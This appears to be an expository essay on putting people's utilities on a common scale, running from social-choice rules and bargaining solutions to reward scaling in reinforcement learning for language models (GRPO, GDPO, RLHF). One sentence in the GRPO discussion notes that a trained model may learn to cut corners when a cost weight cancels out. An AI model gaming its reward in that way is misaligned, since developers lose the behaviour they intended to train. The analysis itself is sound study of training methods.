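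Armstrong has a different worry, that range normalization seems to invite extortion because it uses the worst possible outcome to set the scale. For example, if Ana can add the earlier option F, worth 5 to her and −20 to Ben, Ben's range triples and the group switches from B to A. Ana only has to get F counted as a possible outcome, whereas an ordinary blackmailer has to convince the victim that the threat is real. Ben's best defence is to understate how bad F is for him. If he reports 0 instead of −20, his range returns to 10 and B wins again.

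Variance normalization has the same weakness, since adding F makes A win there too. Max-mean normalization, the rule Armstrong found most appealing, is more resistant because one terrible option among six has a limited effect on the average. B still wins with F included, but if F were worth −30 to Ben, A would win under max-mean too. A broad scale protects better if it covers everything that might arise and gives threats little weight, because making a threat then barely changes the scale.

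### Voting procedures and moral standards

A rule that rewards false reports is a poor way to run an election, at least if voters know much about each other, but it could still be a good standard for someone who already knows what everyone wants. Börgers and Choo's planner, for example, doesn't need to ask anybody. False reports are also not a concern for a person weighing moral theories, the main case in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, because theories don't report their own values. The honesty argument therefore gives variance normalization little support as a standard, because the advantage it describes matters only when people could lie.

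Knowing everyone's preferences doesn't remove the incentives to adopt extreme preferences or make threats, because adopting a preference changes what a person actually wants, and making a threat changes the available options. A planner who knew that Ana had trained herself to care only about A would still choose A under range normalization. The planner could instead use her earlier preferences and exclude options that somebody created as threats, but no normalization includes a rule for deciding which preferences and options should count.

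## Can a group choose without putting utilities on a common scale?

All the rules so far set a scale for each person's utilities and then add the utilities up. A group can also use a rule that gives the same answer whatever scale each person's utilities are on, so nobody has to choose one. The best-known rule of this kind multiplies people's gains instead of adding their utilities.

### Multiplying gains

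Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who can cooperate in several ways and who know what will happen if they fail to agree. Among the outcomes that leave neither of them worse off than this fallback, Nash's solution is the outcome x with the highest product

(u_Ana(x) − u_Ana(fallback)) × (u_Ben(x) − u_Ben(fallback)).

In the original table, Ana's utilities for A to E are 10, 9, 4, 0 and 0, and Ben's are 4, 6, 10, 0 and 5. Suppose they get D if they can't agree. The products are then 40 for A, 54 for B, 40 for C and 0 for E, so B wins. Doubling Ben's utilities doubles every product and leaves B ahead, but with a plain sum it would change the choice from B to C. Adding a constant to Ben's utilities doesn't change the choice either, because his utility for D rises by the same amount and is subtracted before multiplying.

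If lotteries are allowed, Ana and Ben can get a slightly higher product than B gives. If they choose B with probability p and C otherwise, Ana expects 4 + 5p and Ben expects 10 − 4p. The product is 40 + 34p − 20p², which is highest when p is 0.85. Ana then expects 8.25 and Ben 6.6, for a product of 54.45.

Nash derives the rule from four conditions:

- *Efficiency*: the two people don't settle for an outcome if another is better for both.
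- *Symmetry*: if swapping the two people leaves the set of possible utility pairs unchanged, both get the same utility. Nash takes this to express equal bargaining skill.
- *Independence*: if they would choose an outcome from a large set, they also choose it from any smaller set that still contains it.
- *Scale invariance*: it makes no difference which of a person's many utility functions one starts from.

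The proof starts with the pair of gains that has the highest product and rescales each person's utilities so that this pair becomes (1, 1). No possible pair can now add up to more than 2, because mixing a small chance of such a pair into (1, 1) would raise the product above 1. So the set of possible pairs fits inside a square that is symmetric between the two people and has one side along the line where gains add up to 2. If everything in the square were possible, efficiency and symmetry would select (1, 1). By independence, (1, 1) is also the solution for the smaller set.

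The rescaling in this proof amounts to a normalization. Dividing Ana's utilities by 8.25 and Ben's by 6.6 makes the two utilities add up to 2 for B and for C, and to 1.82 for A. The ratio r of Ana's weight to Ben's is 0.8, the value at which B and C tie in a weighted sum. Ana's preferences alone don't determine her weight, because 8.25 is her gain from the agreement that the rule is supposed to find, and that gain also depends on Ben's preferences and the fallback.

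The weights can be far from equal. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter their belongings, and under the solution Bill gains 12 in his units and Jack gains 5 in his. Each of Jack's units therefore counts 2.4 times as much as one of Bill's. Bill gives Jack a ball worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, although maximizing the plain sum of their utilities would leave it with Bill.

### Equal shares of the best possible gain

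*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) derives a different solution from a different set of four axioms. Each person's largest gain is the most they could gain from any agreement that leaves nobody below the fallback. The solution is the efficient outcome that gives both people the same share of their largest gain. Rescaling a person's utilities cancels here too, because it multiplies their gain and their largest gain by the same number.

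With D as the fallback, the largest gain is 10 for both Ana and Ben. In a lottery that picks B with probability p and C otherwise, their shares are equal when 4 + 5p = 10 − 4p. The solution is therefore two thirds B and one third C, which gives each of them 7.33. No sure option gives them equal shares. If they can't use lotteries, they might choose the option whose smaller share is largest, which is again B.

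Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution differs from Nash's in satisfying an axiom about new opportunities. As *On relative egalitarianism* (Sprumont, 2012) describes it, adding possibilities shouldn't make anyone worse off if each person's lowest and highest utilities stay the same. Suppose Ana and Ben discover an option G, worth 10 to her and 6 to him. Nash's solution becomes a lottery that gives G with probability 11/12 and C with probability 1/12. Ana's expected utility rises to 9.5, but Ben's falls from 6.6 to 6.33, even though G is at least as good for him as B, previously the most likely outcome. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution, both expected utilities rise to 7.6.

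That rule in turn violates Nash's independence condition. Removing A from the original list lowers Ana's largest gain from 10 to 9 and the chance of B from 67% to 58%. Nash's solution stays the same because it never included A. Which rule one prefers probably depends on whether one thinks Ana's claim is stronger because she could have had A.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's shares are range-normalized utilities, with each person's fallback at zero and largest gain at one. Their rule equalizes the shares, while relative utilitarianism adds them. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, extends the rule to larger groups by making the smallest share as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on.

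*Social Choice Rules with Responsibility for Individual Skills* (Nakamura, 2025) describes a family of rules that ranges from adding people's shares to equalizing them. The planner starts with a set of possible weightings of the people, calculates an option's weighted sum of shares under each, and judges the option by the lowest sum. This is relative utilitarianism if the set contains only equal weights, while only the smallest share matters if the set contains every possible weighting.

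Nakamura also offers an unusual defence of scale invariance. Suppose utilities are comparable, and Ann and Bob are dividing capital that each will use to produce goods. If everything Ann could achieve doubles, scale invariance requires the planner to double what she gets and leave Bob's utility alone. Nakamura thinks this can be right if Ann became more productive through effort, but not if the increase comes from talent or her parents' income. So if a common scale exists, a rule that ignores it favours people who have more to gain.

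Both rules still depend on the shape of each person's utility function. In the earlier cake example, where Ann's utility is her share and Bob's is the square root of his, relative utilitarianism gave Ann 75% if both were honest. If neither gets any cake when they fail to agree, Nash's rule gives her 67% and Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives her 62%, so Bob still gets less than half because he is risk-averse.

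### What happens without an agreement

Both rules need a fallback, and it can matter as much as any choice of scale. Merely listing the earlier option F, worth 5 to Ana and −20 to Ben, no longer changes the choice as long as D is the fallback, because Ben would never agree to it. But if F is what happens when talks fail, Ana can hold out for much more:

| Fallback | Utilities there (Ana, Ben) | Nash, sure options | Nash, with lotteries | Kalai-Smorodinsky, with lotteries |
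|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0, 0 | B | 85% B, 15% C | 67% B, 33% C |
| E | 0, 5 | C | 22.5% B, 77.5% C | 44% B, 56% C |
| F | 5, −20 | A | A | 34% A, 66% B |

The person who is better placed in the fallback gets more of what they want. This is plausible as a prediction about bargaining but troubling as a standard of fairness, since Ana might have arranged F as a threat, and equal bargaining skill doesn't make the starting positions equal.

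One could measure gains from each person's worst option instead of from a fallback. *Relative Nash welfarism* (Sprumont 2017) shows that ranking lotteries by the product of these gains follows from a weak Pareto principle, anonymity and one further axiom. Under that axiom, the ranking of two lotteries mustn't change when a new option is added that everyone likes at least as much as their original worst. The rule doesn't depend on anyone's best option, which is an advantage over relative utilitarianism when the best is hard to identify. But F then affects the result again, because it lowers Ben's worst from 0 to −20, and A beats B by 240 to 234.

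The product works best when the fallback is obvious, as when people divide goods and anyone could end up with nothing. In *The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare*, Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues find that maximizing the product, called Nash welfare, is strikingly fair even when the goods can't be split. It guarantees envy-freeness up to one good, which means that nobody would prefer another person's bundle once some single good is removed from it. Maximizing the product is the same as maximizing the sum of the logarithms of people's utilities, and no other rule that maximizes a sum of some function of utilities guarantees this standard. Celine, Suksompong and Yuen show that this remains true when utilities are already normalized, provided there are at least three people.

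Envy-freeness seems to be the best case for doing without a common scale. Ann envies Bob if she prefers his bundle to her own, so checking for envy requires only her own utilities, not a comparison of her satisfaction with his.

Many public decisions have no such fallback. If the status quo is used as the fallback and every change makes somebody worse off, no change is acceptable, which leaves no changes to compare using the product.

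Scale invariance doesn't guarantee equal treatment either. In *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026) study how to measure what a group loses when its members act selfishly. In their example, tripling one player's payoffs leaves everybody's behaviour unchanged but moves the usual measure, a ratio of two sums, from 3/2 to 13/8, while a ratio of products stays at 9/4. They draw on a result in social choice theory that applies when neither the units nor the zeros of people's utilities are comparable. If the group's ranking of two outcomes may depend on no other outcome apart from a fixed baseline, then under some standard conditions the group must rank by a product in which each person's gain over the baseline is raised to some positive power, which can differ between people.

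The powers determine how much each person's gains count, as weights do in a sum. If the group squares Ben's gains but not Ana's, C beats B by 400 to 324, and C still beats B however anyone's utilities are rescaled. Equal powers follow from anonymity, as equal weights did for the normalized sums.

### Ranks

A group could also ignore utilities and use only rankings. The Borda count gives an option one point for each option a person ranks below it and half a point for each option tied with it, then adds up the points from everyone. Ana gives A 4 points, B 3, C 2, and D and E half a point each. Ben gives C 4, B 3, E 2, A 1 and D 0. B and C tie with 6 points, ahead of A with 5.

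Rescaling Ben's utilities can't affect this, because it doesn't change his ranking. But the points are also a scale. They treat every step between neighbouring ranks as equal, so Ana's step from A to B, worth 1 unit of utility, counts the same as her step from B to C, worth 5. Everyone without ties also gets the same range and variance. The Borda count therefore compares how much different people care, as the other rules do, and it measures how much someone prefers one option to another by the number of options they rank in between.

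This makes the result depend on which options are listed. Adding F breaks the tie in favour of B, because Ana ranks F between B and C. If the added option is instead H, worth −1 to Ana and 8 to Ben, C wins by 8 points to 7, because Ben ranks H between C and B. Neither addition is a serious candidate, since both people prefer B to F and C to H. Anyone who controls the list can help their favourite by adding a slightly worse version of it that their opponents dislike.

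Some theorists regard the options in between as legitimate evidence. Peitler and Schlag mention that Donald Saari and Eric Maskin each weakened Arrow's independence condition to let the ranking of two options depend on how many others lie between them. Sprumont gives an example that counts lotteries instead of options, where a person's utility for an option is the proportion of available lotteries that they don't prefer to it. This measure is less crude, but adding an option still changes the set of lotteries and therefore the utilities.

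### Preferring a coin toss

Peitler and Schlag object that Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's choices can't come from a group preference that satisfies the expected-utility axioms. In Ana and Ben's case, Nash's rule ranks the lottery between B and C above getting either one for certain. But a group that follows expected utility values the lottery at 0.85 times its utility for B plus 0.15 times its utility for C, and this average can't be higher than both utilities. The same argument applies to Kalai and Smorodinsky's two-to-one lottery.

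The group could restore expected utility by calculating the product for each sure outcome and then averaging those products. A coin toss between A and C would then be worth 40, and the earlier compromise, worth 6.5 to each person, would be worth 42.25. The group would choose the compromise even though both people prefer the toss. By Harsanyi's theorem, only a weighted sum avoids such conflicts.

One defence is that groups shouldn't follow expected utility. If Ana and Ben want opposite things and there are only two options, tossing a coin is no better under relative utilitarianism than giving Ben his way. Peter Diamond and Amartya Sen argued that the toss is better because it gives both people a chance. Sprumont builds this concern into relative egalitarianism, which compares options by the lowest zero-one utility that anyone gets, then by the second lowest if those are equal, and so on.

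Sprumont derives the rule from five axioms. Three are the Pareto principle, anonymity and the condition that people who are indifferent between two options don't affect how the group ranks them. The fourth is that adding new options doesn't change how the group ranks the existing ones if everyone's best and worst stay the same. Sprumont sees no compelling ethical reason for this axiom and defends it mainly as convenient. The fifth, preference for compromise, requires that if people disagree about two options but all rank a third between them, the group finds the third at least as good as the worse of the two.

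The fifth axiom requires more than fair lotteries, so someone who wants only to give both people a fair chance doesn't have to accept it. Suppose a new option is worth 4.1 to both Ana and Ben, and D is still at the bottom of both their scales. Relative egalitarianism ranks the new option above A, because the lowest utility rises from 0.40 to 0.41 on the zero-one scale. Ana loses 5.9 units so that Ben can gain 0.1. Sprumont acknowledges that the axiom favours even very poor compromises.

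Even the milder view runs into a problem if Nash's lottery comes up C. The group then has an option that its own rule ranks below B, and it would prefer to draw again. To stick with C, the group has to accept that the chance Ana had before the draw still counts after she has lost.

Another defence is that Nash meant his solution to describe how much each of two rational people should expect to get from a chance to bargain, not what they prefer as a group. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) derives a solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation in which each player decides what to do. Two people can reach a deal without sharing a ranking of all the deals they might have made, so the expected-utility axioms don't apply to them as a pair. An arbitrator who maximizes the product because it is fair can't use this defence. Trockel (2005) points out that if the product represents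 a planner's preferences, any fairness in the solution must be hidden in those preferences.

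## How are reward functions put on a common scale in machine learning?

A reinforcement learning system learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. If several people want different things from one system, its designers can give it a reward function for each person and train it on the sum. The units of these reward functions are as arbitrary as those of utility functions. Designers often estimate a person's reward function from their behaviour, which doesn't reveal the function's scale or zero point. Someone who maximizes R would act the same way if they maximized 2R or R + 5.

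Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) start from this problem in *Policy Aggregation*. In their model, people share an environment with states, actions and known probabilities of moving between states. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Person i's return from a policy π, written Jᵢ(π), is the average reward under π according to i's reward function.

To normalize a reward function, they replace Rᵢ with

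(Rᵢ − min Jᵢ) / (max Jᵢ − min Jᵢ),

where the minimum and maximum run over all policies. This is range normalization with policies as the options. The scale depends on what a policy can achieve over time. If no policy can collect a reward of a million more than once in a million steps, that reward adds only about 1 to the range.

Adding the normalized functions would be relative utilitarianism, but Alamdari and colleagues use the formula only to simplify their notation. They look for rules that give the same answer on any scale.

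### Ranking policies by volume

The Borda count is one such rule, but it requires counting the options ranked below each option, and there are infinitely many policies. Alamdari and colleagues measure volume instead. They describe each policy by the share of time the system spends in each state taking each action. The possible lists of shares form a many-sided solid, and a person's score for a policy is the fraction of the solid's volume occupied by policies the person likes no better than that one. Rescaling a reward function doesn't change this fraction.

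One rule adds up the fractions, as in the Borda count. Another, max-quantile, maximizes the lowest fraction. There is always a policy that gives everybody a fraction of at least 1/e, or about 37%. The policy at the solid's centre of mass does this, because any flat cut through a convex solid's centre of mass leaves at least that share of the volume on each side.

But volume depends on how the designers list the actions. Suppose a system repeatedly plays either Ann's favourite song or Bob's. Playing each song half the time gives both people a score of 50%. If the designers list Bob's song as two separate actions, policies that play it often take up more of the volume. The same half-and-half policy now scores 75% for Ann and 25% for Bob, and max-quantile reduces Ann's song to 29% of the time. The duplicate would not affect range normalization.

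The experiments simulate a system that can inspect one of five warehouses at a time. Each person cares about some of the warehouses and loses reward when an incident happens at one of them. In one test, five people each cared about a different warehouse. The researchers measured inequality between people's range-normalized returns with the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone gets the same return. Maximizing the sum of returns almost ignored one person and gave an index of 0.44. The index was 0.29 when the system maximized the lowest return, and 0.02 under both max-quantile and the Borda rule.

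This is little evidence against range normalization. The summing rule seems to have used raw returns, and the researchers had multiplied people's penalties by random factors that could differ twentyfold. The result therefore shows how badly a sum can perform when its units are arbitrary. A fairer comparison would have been between the volume rules and the sum of range-normalized returns, since the researchers measured inequality on that scale.

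Much of the work since then has been on language models, where developers combine rewards during training and estimate them from people's ratings.

### Scaling the rewards for a batch of answers

Scaling by spread is used in reinforcement learning both as an ethical proposal and as a technical step in training. In 2021 Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman proposed variance voting for systems that act under uncertainty about which moral theory is right. It normalizes the values that each theory assigns to actions by their variance, so that each theory's influence reflects the credence placed in it.

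Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, uses similar arithmetic to train language models. For each prompt, the model writes a group of G answers, and each answer j gets a reward rⱼ. The algorithm then computes the answer's advantage,

Aⱼ = (rⱼ − mean of r₁, …, r_G) / (standard deviation of r₁, …, r_G).

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Normalization is meant to keep training stable by making the updates from easy and hard prompts similar in size.

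With several rewards, developers usually add them up and apply the formula to the total. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, argues that this discards information. Suppose the model writes two answers, and each can earn one point for accuracy and one for format. If one answer earns nothing, the advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other earns one point or both. GDPO applies the formula to each reward separately and then adds the results, so an answer with both points gets 1.41. A final step rescales all the advantages in a training batch together.

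Separate scaling also changes how much the rewards count against each other. Suppose three answers get between −3 and 3 for correctness, and 0 or 1 for format:

| | Correctness | Format | Sum | Advantage, GRPO | Advantage, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.87 | −0.15 |
| Answer 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Answer 3 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.09 | −0.42 |

The standard deviation is 2 for correctness and 0.58 for format, so GDPO gives format about 3.5 times as much weight relative to correctness as the plain sum does. (Following Liu and colleagues, I calculated these standard deviations by dividing by one less than the number of answers, which rescales every advantage equally.) GDPO discourages the most correct answer, which GRPO encourages.

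*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), a report by a team at Alibaba, objects to dividing each reward by its own standard deviation because this changes the reward's effective weight and can change which answer ranks highest. The weights also vary from prompt to prompt, as they do under any narrow normalization. With sixteen answers, breaking the format lowers an answer's score by about 2 points if half of the answers break it, but by about 4 if only that answer does.

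This is a defect only if the designers chose the reward ranges deliberately, rather than the ranges being an accident of how somebody wrote the scoring program. For example, if they gave correctness a range of −3 to 3 because they wanted it to matter more than format, GDPO partly overrides their choice.

Ordinary GRPO can also cancel the weights that designers choose. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* describes training with a reward of 1 for success, minus a small weight λ times the cost of the attempt. When every attempt at a task succeeds, only the costs differ. GRPO divides by the rewards' standard deviation, which is then λ times that of the costs, so λ cancels. A weight of 0.1 has the same effect as a weight of 1, and the model may learn to cut corners to save effort. The Alibaba team keeps the summed reward but doesn't let the divisor fall below a floor when most attempts succeed. For a training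 stage that starts at a success rate of 80%, the floor is √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4.

### Test scores and weights

The rewards in GDPO are criteria such as accuracy, format and length, not people's preferences. Liu and colleagues justify the method by its results. On a benchmark for using software tools, a small model trained with GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy over five runs, against 30.2% with GRPO, and used the right format 80.7% of the time, against 76.3%. On AIME, a set of hard competition mathematics problems, another small model scored 29.4% with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and it exceeded the length limit less often with GDPO. But on an easier mathematics test, a larger model did slightly better with GRPO, at 94.1% against 93.9%.

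These are good engineering reasons for choosing a scale, because developers can check accuracy independently of how they scaled the rewards. They don't apply to scaling people's utilities. If two scales lead to different choices between Ann's interests and Bob's, no test score shows which scale was right.

A reward's influence on the trained model depends on how easy it is to earn as well as on its scale, so equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. Liu and colleagues found that models quickly learn to keep answers short, which is easier than getting them right. Halving the weight on length hardly changed how often a model exceeded the limit. They got better results by rewarding a short answer only if it was also correct. With GDPO, this raised one model's AIME score from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

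In a later application at Apple, *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) trains models to describe images. It scales rewards for correctness, completeness and good writing as GDPO does, then multiplies each by a weight. Normalizing gives these weights a clearer meaning, but the designers still have to choose them.

### Scaling by the history of each group of users

People come back into the picture when a model serves users with different tastes. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, also from Apple, argue that GRPO favours the commonest preferences. Their method, P-GRPO, sorts users into groups and keeps a running record of the rewards that the model has earned from each. An answer with reward R for a user in group p has the advantage

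(R − μₚ) / σₚ,

where μₚ and σₚ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's past rewards.

Suppose a group of users has past rewards that average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model writes three answers for a user in that group, with rewards of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. GRPO compares the answers with each other and gives them advantages of −1, 0 and 1. P-GRPO compares them with the group's past rewards and gives them advantages of 0, 1 and 2. If the past rewards had varied twice as much, P-GRPO's advantages would be half as large.

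The main test used MovieLens, a collection of film ratings by about 6,000 users. The model saw a user's profile and viewing history and had to pick which of four films the user watched next. It was right 65.77% of the time after training with P-GRPO and 63.79% after GRPO. In a separate comparison in the same paper, P-GRPO reached 75.7% accuracy, with a gap of 11.3 percentage points between the best-served and worst-served groups, while GRPO reached 71.9%, with a gap of 12.5 points. Another personalization method was almost as accurate as P-GRPO but had a gap of 23.2 points. When the researchers assigned users to groups at random, P-GRPO's advantage disappeared.

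Under P-GRPO, Ana and Ben would each get their own film, so neither would have to compromise as they do when they must choose one film together. They compete only for influence over the training of a shared model. The scale helps set each group's share of the training signal, but a group with more examples still contributes more updates.

Wang and colleagues present this partly as a matter of equity, since it keeps the model from neglecting minority tastes. The smaller gap is some evidence for that, but most of their results concern accuracy and speed of learning. Neither kind of result helps decide whose preference should win when a single answer has to serve everyone.

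### Raters who use the scale differently

Ratings can bring hidden scales into the data before anybody trains a model. When people score answers from 0 to 100, some use the whole scale and others stay within a narrow band. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for this after training one reward model on everyone's preferences. For each rater, the method fits a straight line,

score = slope × reward + offset.

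A rater may have scored only a few answers, so PEBS moves each rater's slope towards the average across all raters. The rater's own slope gets the weight τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the variance of slopes between raters and V measures the uncertainty about this rater's slope. If τ² and V are equal, a rater with an estimated slope of 20 in a population that averages 10 ends up at 15. PEBS adjusts the offsets in the same way.

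Raj tested this on 1,394 raters from PRISM, a public collection of people's judgments of chatbots. The typical error in predicting a rater's score fell by 8.58%, from 25.5 points with one line for all raters to 23.3 with a line for each. A positive slope keeps the answers in the same order, and all but one rater had a positive slope, so the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly stayed at 68.3%.

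PEBS has two limits as a way to combine preferences. It starts from a single reward model and changes only the slope and offset, so nearly all raters end up with the same ranking of answers and their disagreements don't appear. It also doesn't determine whether a rater with a steep slope uses more of the scale or cares more about the difference. PEBS can predict the score without knowing which, but anyone who wants to add up the raters' preferences has to decide whether to divide the slope out.

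### Choice noise as a unit

Developers more often ask people which of two answers is better, and estimate a reward function from the choices. This is the basis of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The usual model, named after Bradley and Terry, assumes that people choose with some randomness. Someone prefers x to y with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y))).

A gap of 1 in utility means choosing x 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

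The zero of the scale is arbitrary. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that choices between pairs reveal only differences in reward, so developers have to add a normalization or use the differences alone. But the unit is fixed. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (2025) points out that multiplying all utilities by 10 changes the predicted probabilities, though not the order of preference. For example, a gap of 0.5 gives a 62% chance that the option with higher utility is chosen, while a gap of 5 gives a 99% chance.

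The randomness in people's choices provides a unit of utility. If the model assumes the same amount of randomness for everyone, one can add their utilities without further normalization. The result is close to counting just noticeable differences, since choosing the better option 75% of the time corresponds to a utility gap of 1.1 for every person.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, make this assumption and aim for the population's average utility. They show that standard RLHF can miss it because it fits one utility function to everyone's choices. Suppose 70% of users find x better than y by 1 unit and 30% find it worse by 5. The average gap is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8, so y has the higher average utility. But x wins 51.4% of the comparisons, so RLHF ranks x higher. Strengthening the minority's preference would barely change this, because they already choose y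 almost every time. More generally, under some assumptions about the data, RLHF weights people by how unpredictable their choices are, so those with strong preferences get less weight.

The proposed remedy changes the training objective so that only the winner of each comparison matters, not the margin. It recovers the right order if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average. In a simulation with users modelled on real ones, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. It wouldn't help the 30% in the example, whose preferences break the symmetry, because x would still win most comparisons.

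Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the loss can get. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility it achieves, in the worst case. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that one number β, the same for all, determines how reliably a gap in utility shows up in choices. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

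(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β).

If 1% of the time people would choose the worst possible option over the best, β is about 4.6 and the bound is 2.34. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average, achieves this bound. For large β, standard RLHF is at least about twice as bad, and it can be far worse when training has to keep the model close to its starting point, as developers normally require.

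This assumption about utilities is weaker than range normalization, as Gölz and colleagues note, because nobody's utilities have to reach 0 or 1. Ann's could run from 0.4 to 0.5 while Bob's run from 0 to 1, and Bob would then count for more. The shared β makes their units comparable. The ratio also depends on a common zero, since adding 1 to all utilities would change a ratio of 0.8 to 0.4 into one of 1.8 to 1.4.

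Asking each person the same question several times recovers some of the missing information. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, prove that the number of repetitions needed to rank options by average utility grows only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap between two options' averages. A simple method that estimates each person's utilities and averages them can need a number proportional to 1/Δ². Real datasets often have too few responses per person for either. One dataset from a public site for comparing chatbots had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

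However, repeated choices don't show that the unit is the same for everyone. Aiyer and Shao assume a single known β too. Suppose Ann chooses the park over the library 88% of the time, and Bob chooses the library over the park 73% of the time. If their choices are equally noisy, Ann's gap is 2 and Bob's is 1, so the park wins. But if Ann is twice as consistent in her choices, both gaps are 1 and the two options tie. More answers from Ann and Bob would make these percentages more precise, but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

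Some models give each person their own level of consistency. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) compares several that give consistent raters more weight than erratic ones. This makes sense when everyone is estimating the same thing, such as the quality of an essay, because consistency then suggests reliability. When people want different things, it would count Ann's preference for the park more heavily just because she is decisive.

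*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) objects to the unit even for a single person, arguing that how often people choose an improvement can be a poor guide to how much it matters. Almost everyone would choose a medical answer without a spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and almost everyone would choose an answer with the right dose over one with a fatal dose. If the same percentage of people choose each improvement, the Bradley-Terry model assigns both the same gain in utility.

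## Can any scheme be justified without first deciding whose interests count for how much?

Assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy fixes how much each person counts, just as dividing by the range does. Amartya Sen's 1970 objection gives a reason to doubt that any rule can be defended on neutral grounds, without first deciding how much Ann's interests should weigh against Bob's. The zero-one rule treats everybody alike, but so does setting each person's worst option to 0 and scaling that person's utilities to add up to 1.

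The two rules can disagree. Ann's utilities for the park, the pool and the library are 3, 2 and 0, and Bob's are 0, 1 and 2. On the zero-one scale, the park and the library tie. Under Sen's alternative, Ann's utilities become 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and Bob's become 0, 0.33 and 0.67, so the library beats the park by 0.67 to 0.6. The pool comes first under both rules, but the choice of rule matters if the town can't afford a pool.

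### How little symmetry settles

Sen's objection extends far beyond these two rules. Take any positive scale s that meets the requirement s(au + b) = a × s(u), divide each person's utilities by it, and add up the results. Whatever s is, the rule meets three conditions:

- *It respects the Pareto principle.* Each person's weight is 1/s(uᵢ), which is positive. If everyone finds x at least as good as y and someone prefers it, x has the higher total.
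- *It treats people anonymously.* If Ann and Bob exchange preferences, they also exchange normalized utilities, so the group's ranking stays the same.
- *It ignores arbitrary units.* Starting from au + b instead of u changes the normalized function only by a constant.

Infinitely many scales meet this requirement. If we assign any positive number g to each possible set of preferences, then g times the range of u is such a scale s(u), because g depends on the preferences and not on the numbers that represent them. Every such scale has this form, since dividing s by the range cancels the unit and leaves a number that depends only on the preferences.

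Some of these rules are plainly biased, because the three conditions rule out favouring particular people but not favouring people with particular preferences. Let g be 1/2 for anyone who prefers the library to the park, and 1 for everyone else. Bob's weight doubles, and the library wins with 2, against 1.67 for the pool and 1 for the park. A planner who loves libraries can use this rule and still claim to treat people alike, because Ann would also have got double weight if she had preferred the library. In a group where no two people have the same preferences, rules like this can produce any set of positive weights.

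As Börgers and Choo recall, Harsanyi concluded in 1955 that a rational person who makes judgments about welfare must act as if comparing people's utilities quantitatively. A planner who refuses to compare Ann with Bob still has to choose something, and if the planner's choices satisfy Harsanyi's conditions, they imply a rate of exchange between Ann's utility and Bob's, whether or not the planner had one in mind.

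### Equal treatment of equal claims

One reply is to add axioms until only one scheme is left. Since the first three conditions exclude so few schemes, the added axioms have to rule out most of the alternatives.

In *Impartiality and interpersonal comparisons of variations in well-being*, Karni (2003) describes impartiality as "equal treatment of equal claims" and treats it as a restriction on the moral value judgments behind a group's ranking. Applying it requires knowing which conflicts between two people involve equal claims. Karni and Weymark point out that the 2003 paper takes this as given without specifying a basis for it, so different people can reach different answers.

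A planner can define equal claims so as to get any weights they like. Suppose the planner wants Ann to count 99 times as much as Bob on the zero-one scale. The planner can say that Ann's and Bob's claims are equal whenever Bob has 99 times as much of his scale at stake as Ann has of hers. Treating equal claims equally then means being indifferent in those cases, and Karni and Weymark's proof gives weights of 99 to 1.

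Nobody defends that view of claims, but the serious proposals also disagree about when two people's claims are equal. Karni and Weymark treat two claims as equal if they cover the same fraction of the distance between each person's worst and best outcomes. Argenziano and Gilboa treat them as equal if they cover the same number of noticeable steps, and Fleurbaey and Zuber do so if each is worth the same small sum of money at the poverty line. Börgers and Choo's axioms don't mention claims, but the requirement that redundant options not matter leads to Karni and Weymark's view.

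Karni and Weymark consider the possibility that each person's well-being has an objectively correct measure, in which case their rule would almost certainly not add up well-being on that measure. They reply that adding it up might not be morally attractive anyway, because people with a greater capacity for well-being would count for more. They also agree with Philippe Mongin that only a normative claim can establish that von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities measure the intensities that matter for a group's choices. They therefore concede that their theorem starts from a decision about how people should count.

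The axioms can still be useful. Someone may be surer that redundant options shouldn't matter than about any particular weight, and can learn from the theorem what this belief implies. In that case, they accept the axiom first, and the decision about Ann and Bob follows from it. But the same person may find the axiom less attractive after learning that the zero-one rule may be indifferent between giving a dollar to a rich person and giving it to a poor one.

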